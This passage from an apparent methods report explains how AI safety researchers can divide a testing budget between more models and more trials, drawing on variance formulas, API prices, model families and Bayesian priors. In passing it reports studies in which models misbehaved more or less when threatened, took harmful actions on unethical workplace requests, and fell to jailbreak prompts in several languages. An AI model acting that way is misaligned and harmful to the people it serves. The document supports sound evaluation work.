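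How much models differ at baseline also depends on the outcome. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, the same six models had a ρ of 0.361 for hallucination, 0.491 for accuracy in a recognition test, and 0.044 for ratings of relatedness. With 288 trials per model, the whole data set would be worth about 12 independent trials at a ρ of 0.491 and about 127 at a ρ of 0.044. Even the larger of these is less than a tenth of the 1,728 trials run. Because ρ varies this much between outcomes, a team can't safely borrow it from a different outcome, even when the models are the same.

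A new experiment cannot safely rely on older models for an estimate of how much models differ. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reported that messages from a model of average size shifted people's attitudes by 5.77 points. The leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. A researcher planning a persuasion experiment could reasonably have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues later found a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o alone, although they tested conversations instead of single messages.

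*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between them (p = 0.596). But the three groups contained only five, four and three entries, and the studies also differed in topic and type of message. The paper notes that its tests may have had too little power to detect real differences. The families could therefore still differ substantially, so this result doesn't justify setting τ² to zero when planning an experiment.

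## How API prices change the best split

In the threat experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the effect varied between models by about 10 percentage points, which favors testing many models. But a new model usually costs more than another trial on a model that already works, so the best design also depends on prices. If C_m is the fixed cost of adding one model and C_t is the cost of one trial, a study of J models with n trials each costs:

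B = J × (C_m + n × C_t)

The budget B leaves out costs that don't depend on J or n, such as the cost of writing the scenarios. These costs reduce the money available but don't affect how to split it.

### The best number of trials per model

The budget fixes the number of models once the team has chosen n, since J = B/(C_m + n × C_t). Putting this into the formula for the variance of the average effect gives:

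variance = (τ² + 4σ²/n) × (C_m + n × C_t) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on n. The term τ² × n × C_t grows with n, because money spent on extra trials could have paid for more models. The term 4σ² × C_m/n shrinks with n. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

n* = 2 × (σ/τ) × √(C_m/C_t)

Raudenbush and Liu derive the same formula for sites in a multisite trial by maximizing the noncentrality parameter. The best number of trials per model, n, rises with trial noise and with the cost ratio C_m/C_t, and falls as models differ more.

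The formula for the best number of trials per model doesn't include the budget. In *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*, List, Sadoff and Wagner (2011) therefore advise economists to work out how many people to sample per cluster, then sample as many clusters as the budget allows. Likewise, a team with a larger budget should add models and keep the number of trials per model the same.

In the threat experiment, σ is about 37 points and τ about 10, so n* is about 7.3 times the square root of the cost ratio. The last column of the table shows how many models a budget worth 20,000 trials would cover at that n*.

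| Cost ratio (C_m/C_t) | Best trials per model (n*) | Models (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | about 2,400 |
| 10 | 23 | 605 |
| 100 | 73 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 729 | 1 |

The splits in the top rows require more independent models than anyone could find. A team that runs out of models should spend the rest of its money on trials, preferably in new scenarios. The budget in the bottom row is too small to support any claim about models in general, because one model gives no information about how much models differ.

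The formula also ignores the fact that critical t values are larger when there are few models. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and a budget worth 8,000 trials, the team could afford six models with about 333 trials each or seven with about 143. Both designs have a standard error of about 4.4 points, but the typical confidence interval is about 4% narrower with seven models. Rounding up is better when the formula gives fewer than about ten models.

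A small error in n, the number of trials per model, does little harm. Running half or twice the best number raises the variance by at most 12.5% for the same budget, and running four times the best number raises it by at most 56%.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,750 trials per model across the two conditions. That would be the best number only if adding a model cost about 58,000 times as much as running a trial, or about $580 if a trial cost one cent. At a cost ratio of 100, the variance of the average effect is 6.4 times as large as it would be with the best split of the same budget. Reaching 80% power with 1,750 trials per model takes about 18 models and costs as much as 33,300 trials. With 73 trials per model, it takes about 29 models but costs only as much as 5,000 trials.

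For baseline rates, the best n is smaller still. It equals (σ/τ) × √(C_m/C_t), where τ is now the standard deviation of the baseline rates. Raudenbush derives this formula for trials that assign whole clusters to a treatment. With the rates from the threat experiment, the best n is about 18 at a cost ratio of 100 and about 177 at 10,000.

### Reasons to run more trials than this

The formula for n* counts only two sources of error, the choice of models and the randomness of trials. If the claim also covers scenarios that the team didn't write, extra trials can pay for extra scenarios, and that makes them more valuable. Suppose each scenario runs once per condition on every model. Ignoring model-by-scenario variance and the cost of writing scenarios, the best n becomes:

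n² = (n*)² + 2 × (τ_S²/τ_M²) × (B/C_t)

If the effect's standard deviations between models (τ_M) and between scenarios (τ_S) are both 10 points and the cost ratio is 100, a budget worth 20,000 trials should go to about 64 models with 212 trials each, instead of 115 models with 73. The best number of trials per model (n) now also depends on the budget. With four times as much money, it rises to about 405, because adding models doesn't reduce the error from having few scenarios. Including the work of writing and checking scenarios would lower these trial counts.

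As before, this favors new scenarios over repeats. Running 35 scenarios once in each of the two conditions gives 70 trials per model, close to the best n at a cost ratio of 100. Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario 25 times per condition.

But they also used the repeats to report a separate rate for each model under each of five kinds of threat, with 175 responses per rate, and found that no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. With 73 trials per model, the standard error of a single model's measured effect would be about 8.6 points, compared with 1.8 for 1,750 trials. To describe each model, a study needs far more trials per model than it would to estimate only the average.

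The same is true of a study of whether the effect varies between models. Raudenbush and Liu's design with 50 sites of 8 people is best for detecting the average effect when a new site costs as much as two participants. When a site costs as much as 20 participants, the best design for the same budget is 10 sites of 28 people. Power to detect the average effect then falls from 77% to 41%, but power to detect the effect variance rises from 22% to 34%.

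### What a model and a trial cost

C_m covers all the work that a team has to repeat for every model:

- Set-up includes getting access, adapting the tool format and dealing with rate limits.
- Checking means reading transcripts to make sure that the model, and not the software around it, caused a failure. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the platform for sharing AI models, reports errors in the test environment in roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks.
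- Judge calibration means comparing the judge model's verdicts with a person's. Zhang and colleagues had an expert label 105 responses, or about ten per model.

Suppose a team labels 105 responses for every model instead, at two minutes each. That takes three and a half hours, and set-up and checking take another two and a half. If a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, C_m is $300.

Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, estimates that rerunning an experiment on a new model costs between $0 and $5,000, depending on the paper. Once the group has replicated a paper, adding a model can take a single command. Most of the work comes before that, because published code is often incomplete or uses different settings from the paper. The group has also found that writing up the results can take longer than the engineering.

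C_t is the cost of tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) plus the cost of judging. The table uses a hypothetical agent run that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000. The prices for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI, those for Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and those for GPT-6 Luna from the vendor Yotta Labs (2026). The last column gives n* if adding a model costs $300 and the variances are those of the threat experiment.

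| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of one trial | Best trials per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.30 | 230 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.24 | 258 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $0.12 | 364 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.06 | 515 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.003 | 2,305 |

At these prices, several hundred trials per model is reasonable, and 1,750 would be too few for the cheapest model, because each model requires $300 of human work. If a team automated most of that work and cut C_m to $3, the best n for GPT-6 Astra would be 23.

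Cheaper set-up also helps more than cheaper tokens. With $10,000, a set-up cost per model (C_m) of $300 and trials at $0.30, the best design has 27 models and a standard error of about 2.1 points. Cutting the price of a trial to a quarter lowers the standard error to 1.9. Cutting C_m to a quarter lowers it to 1.3, provided the team can find 91 models to test.

List prices overstate the cost of long agent runs, because an agent rereads its transcript at every step and companies charge less for text they have recently processed. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million reread tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. If 18,000 of the trial's 20,000 input tokens were reread, the trial would cost about $0.10 instead of $0.24, ignoring any charge for storing the text.

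Judging can cost more than the run itself. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine learning papers, a run costs about $400 per paper. Hugging Face puts grading at $66 per paper with a small judge model and about $830 with a large one. Each trial therefore costs 2.6 times as much with the large judge as with the small one, so the best number of trials per model would fall by a factor of about 1.6.

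*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they got bigger and reasoned at greater length. If C_m stays the same, the best n grows two- or threefold each year for models of a fixed ability and shrinks by a factor of roughly 2 to 4 for the leading models.

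#### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 for each of its 21,730 runs. But running one 50-problem coding benchmark once cost between $4 and $1,600, or from 8 cents to $32 per problem, depending on the model, the scaffold and how much text the agent produced.

Hugging Face's article argues that a statistically credible version would run everything eight times, at a cost of about $320,000. For a claim about models in general, this would be a poor use of money, since the same amount would pay for single runs on 72 models. But the article focuses on reliability, meaning how consistently one agent succeeds at the same task. On a customer service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight runs. Single runs can't measure that drop,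 however many models a team tests. HAL has paused adding new models to work on reliability.

### Splitting trials between cheap and expensive models

The prices in the table differ by a factor of 100, so giving every model the same number of trials spends nearly all the money on the most expensive ones. Suppose a team has already chosen its models and wants the simple average of their effects. If model j has a trial cost c_j and a within-model standard deviation σ_j, the trial error is smallest when the number of trials is proportional to:

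σ_j / √c_j

List and colleagues give this rule for treatment and control groups with different costs. Under the rule, a model that costs 100 times as much per trial as another should get a tenth as many trials. The price table follows the same pattern, with 230 trials for GPT-6 Astra and 2,305 for GPT-6 Luna.

Because the best split depends on the square root of price, ignoring a moderate price difference adds little to the cost. For two models whose prices differ by a factor of four, running equal numbers of trials costs 11% more than the best split for the same precision. If the prices differ by a factor of 100, equal numbers cost 67% more.

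Because the rule depends on σ_j, it can assign too few trials to models that rarely misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 0.2% of trials has a σ of about 4.5 points, and one that misbehaves in 62% has a σ of about 49, so at equal prices the safer model gets about a tenth of the trials. This split is sensible for estimating an average but bad for showing that the safer model rarely misbehaves, which takes thousands of trials. If a model never misbehaves in a pilot, its estimated σ is zero and the rule would assign it no further trials.

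#### The trouble with testing only cheap models

Dropping the expensive models altogether could distort the results, because cheap and expensive models behaved differently in the threat experiment. Within the GPT-5.4 family, smaller models misbehaved more often, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that smaller, cheaper models may carry much more risk when companies deploy them.

The effect of the threat also depended on model size. Adding the threat lowered misbehavior by an average of about 2.8 points in GPT-5.4 mini and nano but raised it by an average of about 2.5 points in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Trial noise alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although four models from one company aren't enough to show that the pattern is general.

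A team that tested only small models could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong, and more trials or more small models would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The team would do better to sort the available models into price tiers, test some from each, and weight each tier by its share of the models that the claim covers. It can then test more of the cheap models without biasing the average.

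### Ten questions per model

For simple question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut the number of trials per model much further. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero.

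Item response theory comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. It estimates an ability θ for each model and two properties for each question, its difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. The probability that a model gives the safe answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If P is this probability, a question gives a² × P × (1 − P) of information about a model. This is highest when the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. A question that nearly every model passes gives almost no information. An adaptive test therefore picks the most informative question, updates its estimate of θ, and repeats.

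Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the method on three-quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. With about ten adaptive questions, it ranked the models on three benchmarks almost as the full versions did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and cut the cost of testing a model by 97% to 99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) covers six safety benchmarks. Adaptive testing saved at least 80% on every benchmark where it could closely reproduce the full ranking.

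Ten is also close to the best n for the threat experiment when a new model costs about as much as a trial. But the savings have limits:

- The error in a model's estimated score was only 18% to 34% lower than with ten random questions. By 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.
- Someone has to run the whole benchmark on many models first, to learn which questions are informative. Here that took up to a million responses, and the savings go to whoever tests the next model.
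- The short test reproduces the benchmark's score, and inherits any gap between that score and how the model behaves in use.

According to Hugging Face's article, researchers have cut some static benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without losing the ranking of models, but the best method for agent benchmarks cuts them by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. That method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved.

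### Planning when the variances are unknown

Calculating n* requires values for σ, τ, C_m and C_t before the experiment starts. A pilot on a few models gives estimates of most of these by showing how many tokens a trial uses, how often runs fail for technical reasons and how long the checks take. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ is also easy to estimate from the pilot, because it lies between 30 and 50 points whenever the rate is between 10% and 90%.

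A pilot can also show whether repeats are worth running. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models on 880 coding tasks, with a budget of 1,100 outputs per model. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then used the disagreements between the two runs to estimate how precise the score was. Compared with spreading the outputs at random over the planned runs, this gave narrower intervals on average in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals are for the score on those particular tasks, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

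The hard part is τ, since even ten models give only a loose estimate of it. van Breukelen and Candel (2018), in *Efficient design of cluster randomized trials with treatment-dependent costs*, point out that researchers can know their costs in advance but not their variances, and recommend a maximin design, which gives the best result in the worst case. It has four steps:

1. Choose a plausible range for the unknown variances.
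2. List the designs that the budget allows.
3. For each design, find the largest variance of the estimate anywhere in the range.
4. Pick the design for which this worst case is smallest.

The table does this for the threat experiment, where the standard deviation between models could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 points. The cost ratio is 100 and the budget equals the cost of 5,600 trials.

| Design | Standard error if τ = 7 | If τ = 10 | If τ = 19 |
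|---|---|---|---|
| 40 models × 40 trials | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 32 models × 74 trials | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 27 models × 104 trials | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 9 models × 500 trials | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

The maximin choice is 40 models with 40 trials each. It loses very little if τ is small, while the design with 9 models does badly in every column. When τ is uncertain, it is therefore safer to plan for a large value and test more models than the best guess suggests.

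A team can also add models in batches. It fixes n, tests perhaps ten models, estimates τ from the spread of their effects and works out how many more it needs. This suits model experiments because n* doesn't depend on the budget and companies keep releasing new models. If effects in the first batch vary as much as those in the threat experiment, and n is 73, the team would estimate that it needs about 29 models in total and plan to test 19 more.

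However, the team shouldn't stop as soon as the interval excludes zero. If it tests at the 5% level after every batch, an intervention with no effect will produce a false positive about 8% of the time with two batches and about 14% with five. The team can avoid most of this problem by deciding in advance to stop at a certain interval width, or by using the stricter thresholds that medical trials apply when they analyze data partway through. Each batch should also include models from every price tier, because a team that starts with the cheap ones may run out of money before it reaches the others.

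## How many independent models can be tested

The sample-size calculations so far treat every model as an independent draw from a population, but models come in families. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano come from one company, which probably trained them on similar data with similar methods, so the second and third add less information than the first. Ten models may provide only as much information as four or five independent ones. Teams also can't always add more models, because companies withdraw some and governments restrict others.

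### Models from the same developer

A model's true effect can differ from the population average for two reasons. Its developer's models may all respond unusually, and the model may differ from its siblings. Call the variance between developers τ_D² and the variance between models of one developer τ_W². Together they make up the effect variance τ². If a team tests D developers with m models each, so that J = D × m, then:

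variance of the average effect = τ_D²/D + τ_W²/J + 4σ²/(nJ)

Only new developers reduce the τ_D²/D term. The share τ_D²/τ², or ρ_D, is the correlation between the effects of two models from the same developer. The design effect works as before, with models in place of trials:

effective number of models = J / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_D)

The ten models in Zhang and colleagues' threat experiment come from five developers. Averaging the threat's effect within each developer gives five numbers, calculated here from the published rates.

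| Developer | Models | Average effect of adding the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | +23.6 points |
| DeepSeek | 1 | +14.7 |
| xAI | 1 | +5.1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | +2.5 |
| OpenAI | 4 | −0.2 |

The average over developers is 9.1 points, higher than the 7.1 points for the ten models because OpenAI's four small effects now count as one. The standard error is 4.4 points and the t statistic is about 2.1, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with 4 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 21 points, compared with −0.2 to 14.4 when the ten models count separately.

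The effects have a standard deviation of about 10 points between developers and about 4 between models from the same developer, so ρ_D is about 0.87. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.99, and dropping Google's two models lowers it to about 0.7. When developers contribute unequal numbers of models, the effective number of models for a simple average is J² / (J + ρ_D × Σm(m − 1)), where m is the number of models from each developer and the sum is over developers. Here that is 100 / (10 + 0.87 × 16), or about 4.2 models. The simple average of 7.1 points then has a standard error of about 5.4 instead of 3.2.

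The next table shows how many independent models a team gets from five developers.

| Models per developer | Models tested | Effective number if ρ_D = 0.3 | Effective number if ρ_D = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16.7 | 5.7 |

If ρ_D is near 0.87, a team that already has one model from each developer gains almost nothing by adding a second. It would need about a dozen developers for 80% power to detect an average effect of 9.1 points. If ρ_D is near 0.3, second and third models from each developer are well worth testing. A team can't tell which is true unless it tests at least two models from each of several developers, so a pilot should do this.

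Averaging by developer also gives xAI's single model as much weight as OpenAI's four, which suits a claim about how companies build models but not one about the models people use most.

### Relations that company names hide

Grouping models by developer assumes that models from different companies are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers using AI models to check each other's software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because companies train on overlapping public text, start from common base models and evaluate against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring how strongly models' failures correlate, and measuring again after every update.

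Models from different companies can be related through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. For example, the Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 partly on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces SCOUT, a method for identifying a model's teacher. SCOUT replaces the words in the model's answers with grammatical tags and compares the resulting patterns with those of possible teachers.

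Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and on twelve public models that other groups had built from those two. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all fourteen on four separate sets of prompts. Ten of the twelve descendants had been trained further without any more R1 answers. The two distilled models began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, so their descendants have weights derived from Alibaba's model and a style learned from R1. A team that tested all twelve would have perhaps one or two independent models, because the twelve share two parents and one teacher.

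*TokenPrint* (2026) found that, after a correction for shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.349 between models trained on identical data, 0.332 between a base model and its fine-tuned version, 0.276 between models of the same lineage, and 0.166 between unrelated models. Distillation moved one Llama-based student 0.10 closer to its teacher even though the two shared no weights.

Such traces may have little to do with safety. A student could copy its teacher's sentence structure and still respond differently to a threat. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether distillation explains why 14 small models share a certain internal arrangement of categories. The preregistered hypothesis failed. Two models trained without a teacher ranked fifth and seventh of the 14, above both Llama models, which Meta had distilled from a larger one.

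A team can still use measured similarity to decide which models to group. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes several tools for this, including PhyloLM, which builds a family tree from the similarity of models' outputs. Grouping models by their similarity on the behavior under study is safest, but estimating that similarity takes the same data as the experiment.

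### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the direct evidence on how alike models are comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
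| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

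Random guessing is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for a different problem, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

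The expected agreement is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so a score of 0 means independence. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did allow for tempting wrong answers, by estimating how often the other models in their study chose the same one. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They also measured how much each pair had in common on unrelated open-ended prompts, using a file compressor that finds shared patterns in two texts. The most similar pairs by this measure had an average excess agreement of 0.167 on wrong answers, and the least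 similar had 0.086, so even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 38 models rather than the 703 pairs, because all 37 pairs that include a given model share its quirks.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. With this correlation, adding more judges could never provide more than about 2.6 independent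 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose errors are equally and positively correlated.

Kohli's result does not imply that nine models in a safety experiment are worth only 2.2. Kohli's correlation arises because the models make mistakes on the same items, and how hard people find those items explains little of it. In an experiment on the effect of a warning, the equivalent is a scenario in which the warning fails on every model. This variation is part of the scenario term, τ_S²/S, which a team can reduce by adding scenarios but not by adding models. If all models respond to the warning in much the same way, τ² is small and the team needs fewer models. The effective number of models for estimating an average effect falls when some models are much more alike than others.

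The most relevant figures from the exam data are therefore the extra agreement between models from the same company (6.6 points) and between models with the same architecture (7.6 points). Both are small next to the developer correlation of 0.87 in the threat experiment. This gap would make sense if companies differ more in safety training than in what their models know, as they may, but five developers are too few to be confident about it.

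### Models that researchers can't test

Companies sometimes retire models while a study is running. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often jailbreak prompts succeed in English and seven African languages. For Grok-3 and Grok-4, it reports only the results obtained before xAI withdrew the models.

Losing models in this way can bias an average, because the lost models may not be typical. Jailbreaks succeeded on Grok-4 in 23.1% of English attempts but 9.0% of attempts in African languages, while the success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 13.9% to 32.6%. Across eight proprietary models in the study, the average change from English to African languages is about +0.8 percentage points, but it would be +3.6 without Grok-3 and Grok-4.

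Governments can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The government lifted the order almost three weeks later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

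Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. Researchers can't easily plan around such restrictions. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finalized a framework for new frontier models in early August but declined to publish it.

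These restrictions fall on the most capable models, so an outside team's sample may lack them just when the newest models matter most. A team can limit the damage by first testing the models most likely to become unavailable, running every condition on one model before starting the next, and choosing replacements in advance.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given period, restrict the number of trials per model, not the number of models. Suppose a company allows 100 agent runs a day and the model is available for only three days. The resulting 300 trials would be plenty for a claim about models in general. With the variances of the threat experiment, using 300 trials per model instead of 1,750 would raise the standard deviation of the measured effects only from about 10.2 to 10.9 points. The cap matters more for a claim about that model alone, because its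 measured effect would have a standard error of about 4.3 points.

Experiments that change a model's training can use fewer models. Most companies that sell access to a model keep its weights private, so outsiders can't freely retrain it. Jang and colleagues note that providers now also prohibit customers from using a model's answers to train competing models.

### Whether open-weight models can stand in

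Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep a copy, retrain it, and run it without rate limits. Kim and colleagues mention a Hugging Face leaderboard with more than 2,000 of these models. But many are modified versions of a few base models. If ρ_D were 0.87 within a base model, 100 fine-tuned versions of five base models would count as about 5.7 independent models.

Open-weight models can also behave differently from the proprietary models that a claim is about. In *TukaBench*, the open models misunderstood prompts in African languages much more often than the proprietary ones did, so a failed jailbreak could mean the model hadn't understood the request. In the test of 30 models on unethical workplace requests, five models from the Llama and Qwen families accounted for 70% of all harmful actions. In the persuasion research, model size had a large effect in open models with uniform tuning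 but no clear effect in models that companies had tuned themselves.

A team could test whether open models are adequate substitutes by running the same experiment on open and proprietary models, but comparing the two kinds takes far more models than estimating an average. If effects vary as much as in the threat experiment, comparing ten open models with ten proprietary ones gives an interval of about 10 points either side of the estimated difference. Narrowing that to 5 points either side would take roughly 66 independent models in total. A small pilot that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that open and proprietary models are interchangeable.

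The case for open models is stronger when the question is about mechanism. If a researcher wants to know whether a training method can cause a behavior at all, finding one open model in which it does is enough. That result does not show how strongly the method affects proprietary models.

### When the number of models can't grow

A team that has no more independent models to test can still spend its money usefully. Suppose it has five unrelated models and the same variances as the invented experiment, with standard deviations of 5 points between models, between scenarios and for combinations of model and scenario. The table gives the standard error for a claim about models in general and for a claim about only those five. Both claims cover scenarios that the team didn't write.

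| Scenarios × repeats | Total trials | Models in general | These five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 2,000 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 × 40 | 4,000 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 200 × 1 | 2,000 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 400 × 1 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Spreading the original 2,000 trials over more scenarios reduces the standard error more than doubling the repeats does. As the team adds scenarios, the standard error keeps shrinking for a claim about only the five models, but it can't fall below 2.2 points for a claim about models in general.

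Repeats add little when a model's behavior in a scenario hardly varies. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, ran several models about ten times on each task of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. Repeating such a task adds almost no information, so the money is better spent on new tasks.

Narrowing the claim requires no more experiments, but the team has to do it everywhere, including the title and the abstract. For example, 4,000 trials can provide good support for the claim "The warning reduced harmful actions in these five models, tested in November."

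#### Testing nearly all the models there are

A claim can also be about a finite group of models, such as every model that a certain regulation covers. This is broader than a claim about only the tested models and narrower than one about models in general. If the team picks J of the group's N models at random, the finite-population correction, 1 − J/N, again shrinks the variance from the choice of models. If the ten models in the threat experiment were a random sample from a group of 12, the factor would be 1/6, and the standard error of the average effect would fall from 3.2 to about 1.4 points. The interval would run from about 4 to 10 points, which excludes zero.

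The correction is valid only if the team defines the group before the experiment and leaves models out at random. If the two models are missing because a government has restricted them, they may differ from the others, and the team can calculate bounds instead. If both had effects as low as the lowest of the ten (−3.8 points), the average for all 12 would be 5.3 points. If both were as high as the highest (27.6), it would be 10.5. The missing models could therefore change the size of the average effect, but they could reverse its sign only if their effects were well outside the observed range.

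If the claim covers future models, they also belong to the group. N is then very large, so the correction factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect.

### Borrowing an estimate of how much models differ

With five models, the spread of the measured effects is a poor estimate of τ. A Bayesian analysis can add outside information by combining the data with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown quantity that the researcher chooses before seeing the data. HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, does this with multilevel statistical models. Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing priors on experience with earlier models from the same family or developer. They also mention that an analysis can include model family as a further source of variation.

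Such an analysis pulls each model's estimate towards the group average, which is called partial pooling. If the other quantities are known, the weight on a model's own result is τ² / (τ² + 4σ²/n), and the rest goes to the average. Suppose a model has a measured effect of 20 points from 70 trials, the group average is 7 points, and σ is 37 points. The model's estimate becomes about 14 points if τ is 10 points, and about 7.6 if τ is 2.

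The estimated average effect also depends on the prior. The next table reanalyses the five developer averages from the threat experiment, using a prior for the average effect that favours no value over another. The prior for the standard deviation between developers is a half-normal distribution, a bell curve cut in half at zero, with about two-thirds of its probability below its scale and 95% below twice its scale. For simplicity, the calculation treats the five averages as exact.

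| Scale of the prior | 95% interval for the average effect | Probability that the average is below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.8 to 14.4 | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 1.2 to 17.0 | about 1% |
| 10 points | −1.2 to 19.4 | about 4% |
| 20 points | −3.5 to 21.7 | about 6% |

The effect is convincing under a prior that developers hardly differ, but uncertain under one that allows them to differ a lot. The widest of these intervals is almost the same as the one from the t test. Five developers are too few to determine which prior is right, but the observed standard deviation of 9.8 points is evidence against the prior in the first row, which treats anything above 4 as very unlikely.

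The example priors in *HiBayES* aren't safe defaults for safety experiments. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 for the spread between models when comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding and reasoning, and a scale of 0.5 for the GAIA runs. Both scales are in log-odds, and at a misbehavior rate of 20% they correspond to about 1.6 and 8 percentage points. The ten models' rates in the threat experiment have a standard deviation of about 1.9 in log-odds, or 1.2 without Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never misbehaved. A scale of 0.1 suits two similar models on a capability test but would be far too narrow for these ten.

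The four standard deviations calculated earlier from published safety data for the effect of a condition range from about 8 to 13 points, so a prior scale of 10 is more defensible than 2 or 5, though it is still a guess when the condition is new. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the experiment to check that it implies plausible results. A team should also publish its interval under several priors and say in the abstract if the conclusion holds only under the narrow ones.
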